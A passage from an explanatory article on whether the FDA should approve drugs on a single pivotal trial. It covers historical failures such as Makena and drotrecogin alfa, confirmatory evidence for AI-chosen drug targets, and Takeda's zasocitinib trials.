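| Aducanumab (Aduhelm), Alzheimer's disease | 1,638 patients; high dose slowed decline by 22% | 1,647 patients, same design; decline 2% faster on the high dose | FDA approved it in 2021 for its effect on amyloid; Biogen gave it up in 2024 |

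A stricter threshold would have prevented drotrecogin alfa from being approved on its first trial alone. That trial had a one-sided p-value of about 0.0025, four times the 0.000625 limit that is equivalent to two trials each significant at a one-sided 0.025. Eli Lilly, the drug's maker, also ran the later trial that led to its withdrawal, so a company's own second trial can be a real test.

Makena is the more worrying case. The published figures from its first trial give a one-sided p-value of roughly 0.00007, which would pass even the strict threshold. However, 55% of the women in the placebo group gave birth early, an unusually high rate. The manufacturer argued that the second trial, run mostly in Russia and Ukraine, had enrolled women at lower risk. That may partly explain why the results differed, but the second trial was nearly four times the size and found no sign of a benefit.

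Once the drugs were on sale, it took ten years to correct the mistake for drotrecogin alfa and twelve for Makena. These cases are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often single trials mislead. Nobody can calculate that rate properly, since many drugs approved on one trial never get a second that tests the same question.

### Confirmatory evidence for a new target

Confirmatory evidence is meant to partly replace a second trial, and how well it does so depends on how well it separates working drugs from useless ones. If a drug starts with a 5% chance of working, one successful trial raises that chance to about 65%, and a second raises it to 98.6%. If the sponsor replaces the second trial with evidence that is three times as common among working drugs as among useless ones, the chance rises to only about 85%.

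On Biostatistics (2026) lists the seven kinds of confirmatory evidence named in the 2023 draft. The table shows how each applies to a drug whose target came from a model and has no approved drugs.

| Kind of evidence | What it could show | For a new, model-chosen target |
|---|---|---|
| Trials of the drug in a related disease | The drug helps patients with similar biology | Missing, unless the sponsor has finished a controlled trial in another disease |
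| Other drugs of the same class | Acting on this target helps patients | Missing by definition |
| Mechanistic or pharmacodynamic | The drug changes the process behind the disease | Available, but weak if nobody knows what drives the disease |
| Animal models | The drug works in a living body | Usually available; weak where earlier drugs worked in animals and failed in people |
| Natural history | Untreated patients do as badly as the control group did | Available for well-studied diseases, but it is not about the drug |
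| Real-world data | Patients in ordinary care benefit | Missing until doctors somewhere prescribe the drug |
| Expanded access, meaning treatment of seriously ill patients outside trials | Some patients improve | Sometimes available, but without a control group |

A new target lacks the two strongest kinds of evidence. Even when evidence from the same drug class exists, it can be hard to use. Arnold & Porter explains that a company relying on the FDA's findings about a rival's drug, without rights to the data, may have to file a different type of application that is subject to patent and exclusivity rules. That route doesn't exist for biological products such as antibodies.

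Citeline's *Confirmatory Evidence* reports that comments on the 2023 draft split over whether animal evidence should count at all. Its value depends on the disease. Animal tests can be a good guide for a bacterial infection because the drug attacks the same microbe in animals and people. They are a much weaker guide for lung fibrosis, where drugs have repeatedly failed in patients.

Natural history data can show that a trial's control group was unusual, as Makena's was. The FDA's example is a trial that shows a marked gain in survival, supported by a registry in which untreated patients die quickly. These data must be separate from any used as the trial's control. They help with any drug, whatever its target, but they can't correct a biased rating or a broken blind.

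The draft also lets early-phase evidence support a highly persuasive trial. The requirement for supporting evidence then filters out very few drugs, because every sponsor needs early-phase evidence to justify a phase 3 trial. Reviewers can also count this evidence twice, as they can a model's score, if they have already raised the drug's prior because it passed phase 2. Protection against a spurious result then has to come from the pivotal trial itself.

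### Evidence from the platform that chose the target

An AI company has more mechanistic evidence than any other kind. The FDA has the flexibility to accept it when scientists understand the disease well and the drug directly corrects a major cause, such as a single faulty gene or enzyme. Imatinib met these conditions, but a drug for a poorly understood disease can't meet them.

Some of the sponsor's evidence is still independent. If chemists make the molecule and show that it blocks the target in cells, that result doesn't depend on how the model selected the target. But the sponsor's evidence on whether blocking the target helps patients often derives from the data the model searched.

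Suppose 20 out of 1,000 proteins drive a disease. A platform compares diseased tissue with healthy tissue and flags 80% of the drivers and 5% of the other proteins. That gives 16 drivers and 49 non-drivers, so a target picked from the flagged proteins has about a 25% chance of driving the disease. The sponsor can't raise that figure by showing the FDA the tissue data, because the figure already accounts for them.

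How much a second set of tissue samples from another laboratory helps depends on whether its errors are related to those in the first. If they are unrelated, the second set will flag about 13 of the 16 drivers and two or three of the false ones, raising the chance that a target flagged twice is a driver from 25% to about 84%. But the two sets may be wrong for the same reason. Scarred tissue contains more of the cells that make scar, so any protein those cells produce will look elevated in every laboratory, whether or not it drives the disease. If this makes 60% of the false flags recur, the chance rises only to about 30%.

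PandaOmics also searched published papers and patents, so a paper that reported the protein in scarred tissue may have helped the model choose it. The sponsor can't then cite that paper as independent support. Useful evidence would come from data that the model didn't use and that could have counted against the drug. For example, people born with a weak version of the gene might get the disease less often, or tissue samples might show less scarring in patients on the drug than in patients on placebo. Sponsors could make the evidence's independence easy to check by recording which data the model used and when data collection stopped.

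### The dispute over the default

Prasad and Makary argue that the two-trial rule made sense when developers tested substances that were probably inert and had few ways to see their effects in the body. They say companies now study a drug's mechanism in detail, so a second trial is one source of confidence among many. A pivotal trial can take years, and they estimate it costs $30 million to $150 million. They also argue that two trials with a bad comparator or a weak endpoint give false assurance, and that reviewers with only one trial to examine can make sure it is a good one.

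The premise about inert substances is only partly right. By the FDA's round figures, 70% to 75% of the drugs that enter phase 3 don't move on, despite the laboratory work behind them. Still, a prior of about 30% is much higher than 5%, and the value of a second trial depends heavily on which prior applies. The table starts with 1,000 drugs and gives each one that succeeds in its first trial a second trial with 90% power.

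| | 30% of drugs work | 5% of drugs work |
|---|---|---|
| Second trials needed | 288 | 69 |
| Useless drugs stopped | 17 | 23 |
| Working drugs wrongly stopped | 27 | 4 or 5 |
| Cost per useless drug stopped | $0.5 billion to $2.5 billion | $90 million to $450 million |
| False share of approvals without a second trial | 6% | 35% |

Prasad and Makary have a strong case for the ordinary drug. A second trial would turn away more good drugs than bad ones, though sponsors could avoid some of those losses by running larger trials. For a drug that is unlikely to work, the same requirement stops about five useless drugs for every good one it loses, at a fraction of the price. In their article, Prasad and Makary reserve the right to ask for more trials when a drug has a "nebulous" mechanism, so the disagreement over AI-chosen targets is smaller than the headlines suggest, provided the FDA uses that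 exception. Analysts at the bank RBC, quoted in BioSpace's *It's Official*, called where the agency will apply its discretion "a key unknown".

Prasad and Makary's argument that reviewers catch more flaws when there is less to read is plausible but untested, and reviewers can insist on a modern comparator whether the sponsor plans one trial or two. A single trial also leaves no spare if something ruins the data. An example in Clinical Supply Leader gives each trial a 4% chance of a serious supply failure, such as medicine that got too warm. With two trials, the chance of losing both is 0.16%, compared with a 4% chance of losing a single trial. But a sponsor that needs both trials has a 7.8% chance of losing at least one, so the two-trial rule isn't safer for the company's timetable.

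Another objection to relying on one trial is that it may exclude many patients with the disease. *From Signal to Certainty*, a paper on the lung disease COPD, notes that major trials exclude more than half of COPD patients. It supports relying on one trial only if the effects are large, the confidence intervals are narrow and the risk of bias is low. Otherwise, it calls for a repeat trial or stronger studies after approval. Studies after approval often run late, so they are a poor replacement for a second trial.

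For a drug on a new, model-chosen target, a second trial with a different design is worth running in most diseases. If the disease is rare and fatal, there may be too few patients for two trials, and delay leads to more deaths. A better compromise in that case is one trial with a stricter threshold, an endpoint the model never used, and outside raters, with a second trial already enrolling when the sponsor applies for approval.

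### Zasocitinib

Takeda's psoriasis pill, zasocitinib, had much less need of a second trial. It works in the same way as Bristol Myers Squibb's approved TYK2 drug, deucravacitinib, which had already beaten placebo in two large phase 3 trials. Takeda also measured it on similar endpoints, and the FDA looks for these similarities in same-class evidence. The phase 2 results were also unusually clear. Armstrong and colleagues reported in 2024 that after 12 weeks, 67% of patients on 30 mg had improved by at least 75% on a standard psoriasis severity score, compared with 6% on placebo.

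Takeda ran two phase 3 trials anyway, with 693 and 1,108 patients, each comparing zasocitinib with placebo and with apremilast. In December 2025 it announced that both had met their main endpoints, which were clear or almost clear skin on the investigator's rating and a 75% improvement in the severity score at week 16. More than half of the patients on zasocitinib had improved by at least 90%, and about 30% had completely clear skin. The FDA should decide in mid-March 2027.

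With effects this large, a trial needs very few patients to show that the drug works. If 60% of patients respond on the drug and 10% on placebo, about 35 per group are enough for 90% power even at the strict threshold. The other patients are needed mainly to reveal side effects and show how the drug compares with apremilast.

The two trials have similar designs, so a design flaw could affect both. But psoriasis is visible on the skin, the gap between treatment groups is too wide for lenient ratings to explain, and another company's drug had already produced similar results. Takeda has also set up a head-to-head trial against deucravacitinib. That trial has a different design and a harder comparison, and it addresses the choice doctors face between the two TYK2 pills.
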